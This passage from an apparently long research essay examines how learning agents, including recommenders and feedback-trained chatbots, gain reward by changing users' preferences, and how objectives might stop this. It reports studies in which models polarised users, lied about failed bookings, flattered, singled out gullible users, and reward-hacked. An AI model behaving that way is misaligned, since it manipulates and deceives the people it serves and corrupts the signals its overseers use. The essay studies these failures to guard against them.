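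For the biased coins from performative prediction, the two parts have opposite effects on the error. If the coin stayed the same, replacing the accurate forecast of 76.7 per cent with 90 per cent would raise the expected squared error from 0.179 to 0.197. But the new forecast also makes heads more likely, which lowers the error by 0.027, to 0.170.

### A smaller variation budget

Steering can also tighten the regret bound, because a smaller variation budget is enough when the agent stops a user's tastes from changing.

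Over a million steps, the user in the example switches about 20,000 times. Each switch changes the ratings by 0.8, so the total variation is about 16,000. Making the user indifferent takes a single change of 0.4, and a user whose tastes are frozen from the start has no variation at all. The restart formula from the bandit results then gives these bounds, before constants and logarithms:

| The user's tastes | Total variation | Regret bound | Bound per step | Learner's reward per step |
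|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep switching | 16,000 | 317,000 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Indifferent | 0.4 | 9,300 | 0.009 | 0.5 |
| Frozen | 0 | 1,400 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

In this calculation, the bound is about 34 times as tight for the indifferent user as for the one whose tastes keep switching, even though the indifferent user gives lower ratings. In Cheung and colleagues' bound for MDPs, regret grows with only the fourth root of the budget, but the same change would still make that bound about ten times as tight.

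The tighter bound is correct, since an agent can more easily keep up with someone whose tastes don't change. But the two bounds measure performance against different users, and the agent has determined which user it faces. A smaller variation budget would just mean an easier problem if the environment alone determined the variation, but here it may mean that the agent has made the problem easier by changing the person.

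The budget also favours lasting influence over influence that wears off, because an agent uses up much less of it by changing someone for good than by repeatedly letting them recover and changing them again. If the system influences Bob without a break, his ratings change once, for a total variation of 1 on the scale from 0 to 1. If it influences him at every other step, his ratings change back and forth at almost every step, and the variation is close to T.

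A designer who relies on old records could make the change harder to reverse. The formula sets the restart interval at about 20 steps for a variation budget of 16,000 and about 23,000 steps for a budget of 0.4. Suppose the designer estimates the budget from records of users who have already become indifferent, and so chooses the longer interval. If one of those users later develops new tastes, the learner could take thousands of steps to detect them.

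### The theorems state their assumptions

One can object that none of this is a fault in the theorems. Cheung and colleagues state that they assume outside drift. Bob violates this assumption, so the theorems don't apply to him. The theorems also don't give the agent an incentive to do anything, because the algorithms are designed to earn reward, and researchers use regret afterwards to analyse how well the algorithms did.

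This objection is right about the mathematics. In Bob's case, total reward favours influence just as clearly as policy regret does. If the reward came from a source that gave no credit for converting him, policy regret would not favour converting him either. By contrast, making a user indifferent reduces dynamic regret while lowering total reward.

The mistake is to use a regret bound to measure how well a system serves users who respond to it. The same bound can be a good measure when the agent's actions don't affect how rewards drift. For example, a small company selling used cars at auction can reasonably assume that dealers' bids would have drifted the same way whatever it did. Low dynamic regret then means that the company earned nearly as much as it could have.

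But the assumption may well be false in consumer choice, which Cheung and colleagues also count among their applications. Stating it openly helps only if the people who use the bound check whether it holds. They can't check this from the proof, and they can't detect a failure from the regret figure, since both of Bob's constant policies have an external regret of zero and a dynamic regret of at most 110.

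Suppose the developers of a recommender showed that its dynamic regret was only 0.01 per step over a million steps. The system might have learned to follow its users' tastes closely, or it might have frozen those tastes early on. To tell these cases apart, the developers would need to know how the tastes would have developed without the recommender, which they can't work out from regret on the rewards that occurred. Whether real learners find policies that freeze tastes is an empirical question.

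## When learners steer in practice

A learner can steer a person without planning to. It only has to repeat an action until the person changes and then compare the average rewards of its actions. How easily this happens depends on how long it holds each action, and for Bob we can calculate when influence starts to look better. (This calculation is again an illustration, not a published result.)

### How long the learner holds each action

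Suppose a learner keeps an average reward for each action, has no information about Bob's preference state, and alternates between influencing him and doing nothing. It then always influences natural Bob and leaves influenced Bob alone. Both actions earn −100 every time, so the learner has no reason to prefer either.

Suppose the learner holds each action for b steps, starting from natural Bob. Doing nothing earns 10 per step. Influence earns 100b − 200 in total, as in Bob's regret table, or an average of 100 − 200/b per step.

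| Steps per action (b) | Average reward for influence | Average reward for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 33 | 10 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 47 | 96 | 10 |

Influencing Bob looks better when the block length b is 3 or more. According to Carroll and colleagues, 3 is also the shortest horizon at which an agent that knows how Bob reacts maximises real-time reward by influencing him. Block length therefore acts as a planning horizon, even for a learner that does not plan. The last row uses the block length that the method for low policy regret gave for two actions and a million rounds.

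In a real run, each block starts with Bob as the previous block left him. If blocks of influence and inaction alternate, every inaction block after the first begins with a reward of −100 because Bob is still influenced. The average reward for inaction in these blocks falls to 10 − 110/b, and influence already looks better at b = 2 (0 versus −45).

Habit can have the same effect as blocks. As in the retraining example, influence looks better to a learner that already picks it at random more than about 35 per cent of the time, so whether the learner steers Bob can depend on early luck.

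A short-sighted learner may also be part of a larger procedure that accounts for reward over a longer period, such as Bandit-over-RL, which chooses the learner's settings based on the total reward over a block of time steps.

### Selection among short-sighted learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They took learners that count only their present reward and added an outer loop to the training, a second procedure that compares learners and keeps the best. They then checked whether the learners still behaved as if only present reward mattered.

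One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1, so a learner that counts only the present reward should defect. If it cooperates, it gives up immediate reward to improve its own future conditions, which represents unwanted influence on the environment in this test. The test is stricter than Bob's example because cooperating always lowers the immediate reward, whereas Bob, once influenced, immediately rewards further influence.

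Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, although their reward function and discount factor had not changed. A learner that had happened to cooperate was in a better state when the outer loop measured its reward, so the loop was more likely to copy it.

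Cooperation was more common when the outer loop selected more often. It appeared even with selection after every single step, when the loop looked no further ahead than the learners did. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner likely to cooperate now probably also cooperated a moment ago, and so tends to be in the better state already. Two further experiments support this explanation:

- **An outer loop without copying.** With a standard reinforcement learning method as the outer loop, cooperation appeared only when the loop looked at more than one step. This suggests that a longer view is sufficient, but that copying adds something else.
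- **A learner without an outer loop.** A short-sighted Q-learner that usually repeated its favourite action kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Because it repeated itself, its estimates mostly compared cooperation after cooperation (0) with defection after defection (−0.5).

A discount factor of zero isn't enough to guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Krueger and colleagues largely restored short-sighted behaviour by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited the next learner. Cooperation then fell to near its original level, although it still reached 20 per cent in some small populations.

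They also built a toy news recommender in which seeing a topic always increases a user's interest in it, and how often users return depends on how much they like the top story. Any recommender here will therefore change its users, so the experiment tests whether an outer loop increases that change.

In 20 trials with 20 learners each, an outer loop selected learners for accuracy in predicting clicks. Accuracy rose sooner than with ordinary training, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. Rotating the learners, which had worked in simpler tests, didn't help here.

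By the same reasoning, a company runs an outer loop when it tries several versions of a recommender on separate groups of users and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. Each version has the same users for the whole test, so if it changes them in ways that make them click more, those extra clicks count in its favour. The length of the test corresponds to b in Bob's example.

### Pleasing, deceiving and changing people

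In the news experiment, the audience usually ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. A recommender can achieve this by driving people away, without changing anyone's mind. Even when the same people stay and give higher ratings, the learner may have done any of three things:

- It may have **pleased** them, by finding more of what they already liked.
- It may have **deceived** them about the result, so that they gave a rating they would withdraw if they knew the truth.
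- It may have **changed** their preferences, so that they stand by the new rating even when they know all the facts.

In a DR-MDP, a successful lie also changes the preference state θ, because θ includes beliefs. Experiments still need to distinguish lies from changes in what someone wants, since correct information should undo the effect of a lie but not a change in wants. A researcher can't tell from the reward alone which of the three happened.

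### Polarising users to satisfy them later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied the third outcome. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others.

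Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that when left-wing users see a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent. Right-wing users react the same way to left-wing posts. This rule heavily simplifies the findings of studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan.

Suppose each opposing post multiplies the click rate by 1.1 (a number chosen here for illustration). Seven right-wing posts then raise the strong left user's click rate from 40 to 75 per cent. The recommender loses about two clicks while showing them, because the user would have clicked on left-wing posts more often. Over the remaining 23 recommendations, the higher rate adds about eight clicks.

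Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent on five such users, and it learned this kind of strategy. It tested left-wing users' reactions for roughly the first quarter of the run, showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The agent used the same strategy on users who were not in its training set, and repeated training runs produced it again.

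The agent didn't try to polarise the centrist user, whose preferences don't change under the rule. This is evidence that the agent was exploiting the users' reactions, and that it steers users only when doing so can increase its reward.

A much simpler recommender did about as well. It chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with the source that had earned the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a further reason for concern, because training led to a polarising policy even though a less manipulative one would have earned a similar reward. But the result also suggests that deliberate steering added little reward in this environment.

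The comparison can't show exactly how little, because about a third of the simple recommender's random posts also came from the opposing side, so it polarised people by accident. A cleaner comparison would use a recommender trained on users whose preferences never react. Kasirzadeh and Evans use that comparison to define the exploitation of user tampering, but in their experiment they compared their agent with the simple recommender and a random one.

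### Moving users to where they are predictable

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a whole run. Each simulated user's preference and each item is represented as a direction, and users engage more with items whose directions are closer to their own.

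The users' preferences start at around 130 degrees. Their choices are less random near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more reward from users whose preferences have moved there. Users also tend to adopt preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy. A recommender can therefore change what they want by changing the mix of content.

Carroll and colleagues scored the items that users chose in three ways, averaged over 1,000 runs:

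| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted recommender | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted recommender, but the items users chose had a slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The last row uses the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. Reinforcement learning did worse on this measure too. The short-sighted recommender also changed its users' preferences, but less.

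This experiment can measure preference change directly only because the users are simulated. A real platform can record people's choices but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a model of the users from records of their choices, then trained a recommender on that model. With the original simulated users, this recommender's engagement was 6.40 and its score by initial preferences was −1.24, so it had learned to steer users even though the model it trained on was imperfect.

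The model was less reliable for detecting the problem. It estimated that the reinforcement learning recommender in the table would score 1.28, instead of −0.08, by initial preferences. It still ranked this recommender below one trained with a penalty for induced shift.

In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a recommender learns from a fixed model of user engagement, so it can try different items on the same simulated user without risky experiments on real people. But if the model also captures how people's tastes respond to what they see, a learner can practise steering those tastes before any real user is involved.

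Carroll and colleagues say they chose the setup so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. Their results show that a standard algorithm can find and use an opportunity to manipulate preferences, but not how often real recommender systems have one.

### Language models trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that already had safety training and rarely misbehaved in most of their settings. In each round, the model chatted with the simulated users, another language model generated the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and training made highly rated replies more likely.

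Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, and became more extreme with further training. What the model learned differed from one setting to another:

| Setting | What the model learned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Users want support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage them | Pleasing |
| Users ask political questions that reveal their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view | Pleasing |
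| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim that it succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking | Deception, or changing a decision |
| Users are unsure whether to do something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more of them do it | Deception by omission, which changes a decision |

The last setting comes closest to steering, because users who took the harmful action had a good experience in the short term and then gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They measured what users did within a conversation, not whether users' preferences had changed permanently.

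Steering like that in Bob's example had little chance to appear, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns and influencing Bob increases reward only from the third step. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attribute this to unstable training. It could also be that longer influence brought little reward in these settings, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

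Their clearest result comes from a version of the first setting in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement of harmful wishes. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. It gave them harmful replies and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

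When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant no longer learned to lie about failed bookings. Instead, it learned to get good ratings in a subtler way, by discouraging people from booking at all.

The same pattern appeared with Gemma-2, another family of language models, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters. None of this involved real users, but Williams and colleagues cite a study with human evaluators in which Wen and co-authors (2024) found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead people about whether its answers to factual and programming questions are correct. This is evidence that models can deceive people, but not that they change people's preferences.

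### Live tests on real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test on a working chatbot. Training for two versions gave weight to a prediction of whether users would leave a "Love" reaction, with more weight in the aggressive version than in the moderate one. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The moderate version received 9.73 per cent more Love reactions than the original, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

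The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The paper calls this reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the job. The test shows that training on reactions can please real users and that a model can learn to exploit the signal. People who had always liked cheerful replies would produce the same increase, so the result isn't evidence that their preferences changed.

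A better-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the sycophancy along with other changes. Willison (2025) highlights OpenAI's view that the changes together weakened its main reward signal. The episode is therefore not a clean test of user ratings alone.

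OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help against flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, but the longer horizon can also reward a learner for changing people, as it does with Bob.

Real users can also resist. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed the flattery, stopped having conversations with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. A system that loses users this way has less to gain from flattering them. But another user wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." These comments come from people who chose to discuss the subject, so they don't show how common either reaction is.

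### How far real preferences move

The simulated experiments all assume that people respond in ways a learner can exploit. The ones about recommenders also specify exactly how tastes change, so the size of the effect depends on the researchers' choices. *SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to play the users instead of a fixed rule. When 50 of these simulated users saw only action and horror films, they came to rate those genres higher, particularly after 20 pages of recommendations. The paper calls for more validation on other data, and the language models may have been partly reacting to how often the genres appeared in their instructions.

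The outcome depends heavily on how users are assumed to react. In the numerical model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), the platform keeps giving each user the same recommendation. The population's opinions come to closely resemble the recommendations if users don't adjust how they respond, but keep their original spread if users gradually consume less of the recommended content.

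Field experiments avoid such assumptions but usually measure choices rather than tastes. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix to measure how recommendations affect what people watch. In each of eight groups of about a million users, Netflix recommended one category, such as television series, more often than usual and other titles less often. A viewer might watch more series because they are easier to find, so a change in viewing does not necessarily mean that the viewer's taste has changed.

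One could test for a change in taste by restoring the usual recommendations and checking whether the extra viewing continues. This test could mislead if the recommender has learned in the meantime. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a temporary campaign on a platform led to lasting changes in engagement. The paper attributes these changes to the recommender, which learned from what people did during the campaign and adjusted what it showed them. The campaign may have revealed interests they already had. A test of changed preferences would therefore need to give the campaign and control groups the same recommendations afterwards, from a system that had not learned from the experiment.

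Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice had "yet to be measured". The Netflix and campaign experiments are about viewing and engagement, so they don't measure this influence. If people's tastes are hard to change, a learner may lose more reward by steering than it gains, and the strategies found in simulation would fail on real users.

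A small effect over a few weeks wouldn't settle the matter, however, because slow steering can take a long time to produce a net benefit. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists short observation periods among the main limits of field studies. In the version of Bob's example with a margin of 0.1 points, influence needed 1,102 steps to become the better option, which would take about three years at one step a day.

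## Guarantees that give no credit for changed preferences

Any measure that uses Bob's ratings at the time gives the system credit for changing him. One remedy is to score the system by the preferences he would have had if it had always done nothing. Carroll and colleagues use the term "natural reward evolution" for the way these preferences develop, and count any departure from it as influence. Designers can't observe this inaction baseline while the system is running, so they first have to estimate it.

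### What a test for change can detect

The designer could first check whether anything has changed. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that needs only stored data. It checks whether the actions' Q-values stay the same over time. If they do, the best policy also stays the same.

The test splits the records at some time and estimates the Q-values separately from the data before and after it. It multiplies the difference between the two estimates by the square root of (share of data before × share after). This weight is 0.5 for a split in the middle and 0.3 for a split that leaves 10 per cent of the data on one side. The test repeats this for every split except those near the ends, then compares the largest result with simulated results for a case in which nothing changed. It can detect both sudden and gradual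 changes.

Li and colleagues applied the test to a 2018 study of medical interns in the United States, who received occasional phone prompts to move more. The state included mood, sleep and step counts, and the reward was the step count. Interns may get used to such prompts or tire of them, which would be a change caused by the agent. In some medical specialties, allowing for change added about 100 steps per person per day.

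But bad weather could also make prompts less effective, and the test detects when a change happened but not what caused it. The proposed remedy is to learn only from data since the latest change, which fits the next policy to the interns as they are now, even if the prompts made them that way.

The test can also miss changes that the agent causes. Suppose a system decides by coin flip whether to influence Bob, and nobody records his preference state. His preferences change at about half the steps, but the average reward is 0 for influence and −45 for inaction in both the early and late records. The test finds no change because the system affects Bob in the same way throughout.

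Suppose the system influences Bob 10 per cent of the time in the first half of the records and 90 per cent in the second. The average reward for influence rises from −80 to +80, which looks like drift. This apparent drift would disappear if the records included the system's previous action, since that action determines his preferences.

### Comparing people with and without the agent

To separate the system's effect from that of outside events, a designer needs to compare people who had the system with similar people who didn't, usually by withholding it from a randomly chosen group and asking both groups the same questions over time. Outside events affect both groups equally on average, so the group without the system provides an estimate of the inaction baseline. If 30 per cent of that group believe a conspiracy theory after an election, compared with 36 per cent of the group with the system,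 the system raised belief by about 6 percentage points.

Detecting small effects requires large groups. If about half of people hold a belief, a study needs about 39,000 people per group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point. It needs only about 1,100 per group to detect a difference of 6 points.

A designer could instead switch the system off for everyone during randomly chosen periods. This works for Bob, who returns to his natural preferences after one step of inaction, as long as the designer ignores the first step of each period. It doesn't work if a single exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist for life, because he will still be one when the system is off.

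Separate groups can reveal permanent changes, but only if the groups don't affect each other. If Bob sends conspiracy videos to friends who don't have the system, the difference between the groups will understate the system's effect. The comparison also gives only averages, so it can't show how Bob himself would have developed without the system.

### Separating what the agent can't affect

Another approach is to look for the outside part of the change in existing records. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state of an MDP into two parts, x and e. The part x is exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value:

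P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) × P(e′ | e, x, a).

For a self-driving car on its way to an office, x could be the level of traffic and e the car's position. Traffic affects the car's travel time, but in this model the car's route doesn't affect the traffic.

If the reward is also the sum of an exogenous part R_exo(x) and an endogenous part R_end(e, x, a), the highest expected total reward from any state splits in the same way:

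V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x).

No action can change V_exo, so a policy that maximises the endogenous reward also maximises the whole. The learner can therefore subtract the exogenous reward, which often makes the remaining reward less noisy. (It can make the reward noisier if the two parts tend to cancel out.)

When the exogenous parts of the state are unknown, Dietterich and colleagues search for combinations of state variables whose next values, given their current values, are almost uncorrelated with the action and the rest of the state. They then use these combinations to predict the reward, and treat the unpredicted part of the reward as endogenous.

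They tested this on a simulated mobile phone network, built from five days of data on 105 cells. The reward depended on how many users had low bandwidth, and so partly on how many people were using their phones. Q-learning with the endogenous reward reached its final performance after 165 steps. With the full reward, it had achieved 73 per cent of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

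This method leaves the incentive to steer Bob's preferences in place. His preference state depends on the system's actions, so it belongs to e, and any reward from changing it remains in the endogenous part. If the method removed other fluctuations in his ratings, the learner might discover sooner that influencing him increases its reward.

The method also labels variables as exogenous or endogenous without measuring how much of a change each cause produced. If both the news and the system affect Bob's preferences, those preferences are endogenous even if the news caused most of the change. If the system's influence is very slow, the method might even label them exogenous, because the search allows small correlations, even though a tiny effect at each step can add up over thousands of steps.

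### Predicting rewards that depend on past actions

A designer may also want to predict how a new policy would perform without deploying it. Off-policy evaluation does this using data collected under other policies. Chandak and colleagues extend it to agent-caused and hybrid change with a method called OPEN.

Their example is the robot that wears out its motors by running. Suppose it ran on a random 80 per cent of days and walked on the rest. The designer wants to know what it would earn by always walking, but the running makes the recorded return from walking fall by about 4 per cent a day.

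OPEN first estimates the return that walking would have produced on each day. It multiplies the return on walking days by 1/0.2 = 5 and counts running days as zero. The estimates are correct on average but individually very noisy.

It then estimates how the return from walking would have changed from one day to the next if the robot had walked on the first day. This requires a second correction of the same kind, so each pair of consecutive walking days gets a weight of 5 × 5 = 25 and every other pair gets zero. The walking pairs show no decline because walking causes no wear.

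Finally, OPEN fits a rule that predicts the next performance from the current one and applies it repeatedly to forecast later performance. Ordinary regression would underestimate how strongly the next performance depends on the current one, because the estimates of current performance are so noisy. OPEN therefore predicts current performance from earlier performance, which reduces the noise, and uses those predictions in place of the estimates in the regression.

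In this example, only 4 per cent of pairs count. If the method needed ten walking days in a row, it would find them only about once in ten million tries. Chandak and colleagues avoid this with an assumption that a policy's next performance depends, by a fixed rule, only on its current performance and the policy the agent is following now. (A more general version uses several past performances.)

The analysis of OPEN rests on two further assumptions. The policy that produced the records must have had a high enough probability of taking every action the new policy might take, and successive performance estimates must be correlated. If the rules that OPEN fits are also linear, its estimate of how performance changes converges to the correct one as the number of records grows.

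The experiments used four simulations: the robot, a car whose engine wears out, a diabetes patient and a fleet of air ambulances. OPEN usually predicted future performance with less bias than methods that ignored change or assumed outside drift. It did so even for the diabetes patient, where all the drift came from outside. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the rival method's sensitivity to its settings. When change was fast, OPEN's predictions sometimes varied so much that its overall error was high. In the three simulations where the agent caused change, it did so through mechanical wear, so the results don't show how well OPEN would handle changes in people's preferences.

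Bob fits the main assumption exactly. The current reward for influence reveals his preference state, and the system's action determines his next one. With enough varied records, OPEN could therefore correctly predict that constant inaction will earn 10 per step and that constant influence will earn 100 per step once he has changed. But both predictions use the ratings Bob gives at the time, so although OPEN accounts for the agent's effect on him, it still gives the agent full credit for that effect.

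### Scoring by initial preferences

The designer therefore needs a different objective as well as better measurements. The simplest option is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

sum over t of R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The best policy is to do nothing if Bob starts out natural, but to influence him at every step if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. If he then recovered by chance, the system would have to convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob for new ratings from time to time may not help, because if the system keeps him in the influenced state, he will probably ask for more of the same.

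Lock-in can also prevent harmless changes. Suppose a player in the cooking game Overcooked cares only about delivering plates. The player is about to carry an onion to a pot because it is on the way. This would help the team, but the player would then want to carry more onions and deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences would therefore have an incentive to block the pot.

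The same objective can also lead the agent to change someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek strongly wants to be a poet but would hate the life. The best policy by his initial preferences is to encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though he would then rate his life at −10 per step.

In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than his target. The agent can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. Under his initial preferences, this outcome gets a perfect score of 0, compared with −1 if the agent does nothing. Under his new preferences, it gets −5. The agent gets no credit for his new preferences, but it has to change them to give him what he originally wanted.

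### Scoring by the preferences expected under inaction

People's preferences would also change without the agent. A second objective allows for this by scoring each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that time under inaction:

sum over t and θ of P(θ_t = θ | always do nothing) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The original Bob would stay natural if left alone, so the best policy is again to do nothing.

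The result can be different if his future is uncertain. Suppose the news would give him a 40 per cent chance of being a conspiracy theorist at some later step, even if the system did nothing. At that step, the two actions have these expected scores:

- influence: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−100) = −20,
- inaction: 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 10 = −34.

The best policy is then to influence him, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step for certain. The system gets no credit for his changed ratings but changes him anyway. (These probabilities are an illustration, not a published result.)

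This objective can also fail to penalize harm to the person's preferences. In the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues, the user would have kept trusting the recommendations under inaction, so the objective scores every step by the ratings of someone who still enjoys clickbait. The best policy under this objective is to keep serving clickbait. Derek would also have kept his ambition under inaction, so he still becomes an unhappy poet.

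Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's path-specific objectives (2022) rely on a similar idea. An action can affect the reward in more than one way, and a path-specific objective counts only the effects that the designer chooses. Showing Bob conspiracy material affects his rating of that material, but it also affects his later ratings by changing his preferences. The designer would leave out this second effect by calculating Bob's ratings as if the system had not changed his preferences. The best policy would then be to do nothing.

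Carroll and colleagues explain that this approach aims to keep the agent from learning in training that it can gain by changing people. It assumes that accidental influence will usually be less harmful than influence the agent has an incentive to cause. But an agent can change people a great deal by accident. An agent whose only objective was to act as randomly as possible would influence Bob half the time, though it would gain nothing from his new preferences. Accidental influence is less of a concern under a condition that Farquhar and co-authors call "stability". Carroll and colleagues take the simulated recommender in Farquhar and co-authors' own work as evidence that many real settings don't meet this condition.

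### Forbidding or penalising influence

A designer could also rule out influence directly. The agent then maximises real-time reward but may choose only policies under which preferences develop with the same probabilities as they would under inaction:

maximise the sum over t of R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), subject to P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | policy) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | always do nothing),

where H is the number of steps. For Bob, the best permitted policy is to do nothing, and Carroll and colleagues find that inaction is the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

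For a recommender, the constraint may be almost impossible to meet without copying the baseline, since anything it shows might affect its users a little. The constraint also forbids good influence. If the news would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the system would not be allowed to talk him out of it.

A penalty is more flexible, because it allows some influence if the benefit is large enough. For Bob, suppose the system loses λ points for every step at which his preferences differ from the inaction baseline. (This penalty and the figures for it are an illustration, not a published result.) Over T steps, constant influence then earns

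100T − 200 − λ(T − 1),

while doing nothing still earns 10T.

| Penalty | When constant influence earns more |
|---|---|
| None | From 3 steps |
| 80 points per changed step | From 13 steps |
| 90 points per changed step | Never |
| 10,000 points once, for the first change | From 114 steps |

Even a very large one-off penalty only delays the point at which steering gives the agent a net gain. A penalty on every step with changed preferences can prevent that gain, but only if it is at least as large as the agent's gain per step, which the designer may not know. If influenced Bob rated influence at 1,000 instead of 100, the designer would need a penalty of 990 per step.

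In a 2022 simulation by Carroll, Dragan and co-authors, penalizing a recommender for shifting users' preferences raised its estimated score when judged by their initial preferences. But penalizing every departure from the baseline also discourages changes people may welcome, such as a student's new interest in mathematics.

### Requiring every preference state to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that permits some influence. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every preference state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

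EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(always do nothing) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. The agent then picks a policy from this set that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other policy in the set is better for one preference state without being worse for another. They call the objective ParetoUD.

For Bob, only constant inaction qualifies, because every act of influence loses 110 points under natural Bob's ratings. The AI trainer's choice has the same mathematical structure, so Diana gets no help either. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction will be the only acceptable policy in many settings.

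The rule can allow more if the agent has better options. Suppose Bob's system can also show him a cooking video that leaves him in his natural state and that both versions of him rate at +20. Always showing the video is better than inaction by both sets of ratings, so the rule allows that policy.

But the video also makes some influence acceptable. Over 120 steps, inaction scores 1,200 by natural Bob's ratings. A policy that shows the video 110 times and influences him ten times scores

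110 × 20 − 10 × 100 = 1,200,

so natural Bob's ratings don't rule it out. By influenced Bob's ratings it scores 3,200, compared with 2,400 for showing only the video. Both policies are Pareto efficient, and the rule gives no reason to choose the one that leaves Bob alone. The comparison uses total scores, so the benefits of the video can make up for conspiracy material that natural Bob strongly opposes. (This example is again an illustration, not a published result.)

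The rule also permits the system to make the man in the water example anxious, even though his rating falls from −1 to −5. In each of his possible preference states, he would rather drink two units than one. His anxiety doesn't affect the comparison, because each preference state includes a fixed amount of anxiety, whatever the system does.

However, the rule can give a veto to preferences that nobody holds. If the system could make someone object to all help, the ratings they would give after that change would count even if the system never made it.

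The best policies in four of the examples from Carroll and colleagues are as follows, assuming that Bob starts out natural and Diana starts out tired:

| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Influence | Nudge | Do nothing | Show news until the last step |
| Initial preferences | Do nothing | Do nothing | Encourage | Show clickbait |
| Preferences expected under inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing | Encourage | Show clickbait |
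| Real-time reward without influence | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Show news |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Show news |

Real-time reward does better than the next two objectives for Derek and the clickbait user because it counts the dissatisfaction they would feel later. The last two objectives avoid influence in all four cases, but they also prevent the trainer from helping Diana.

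Three other objectives don't solve the problem either. Scoring by the person's final preferences favours influencing Bob even with only one step. A short-sighted agent doesn't influence natural Bob, but it keeps influencing him if he is already a conspiracy theorist. A designer could also choose one preference state as correct, but would then have to justify that choice.

### What counts as doing nothing

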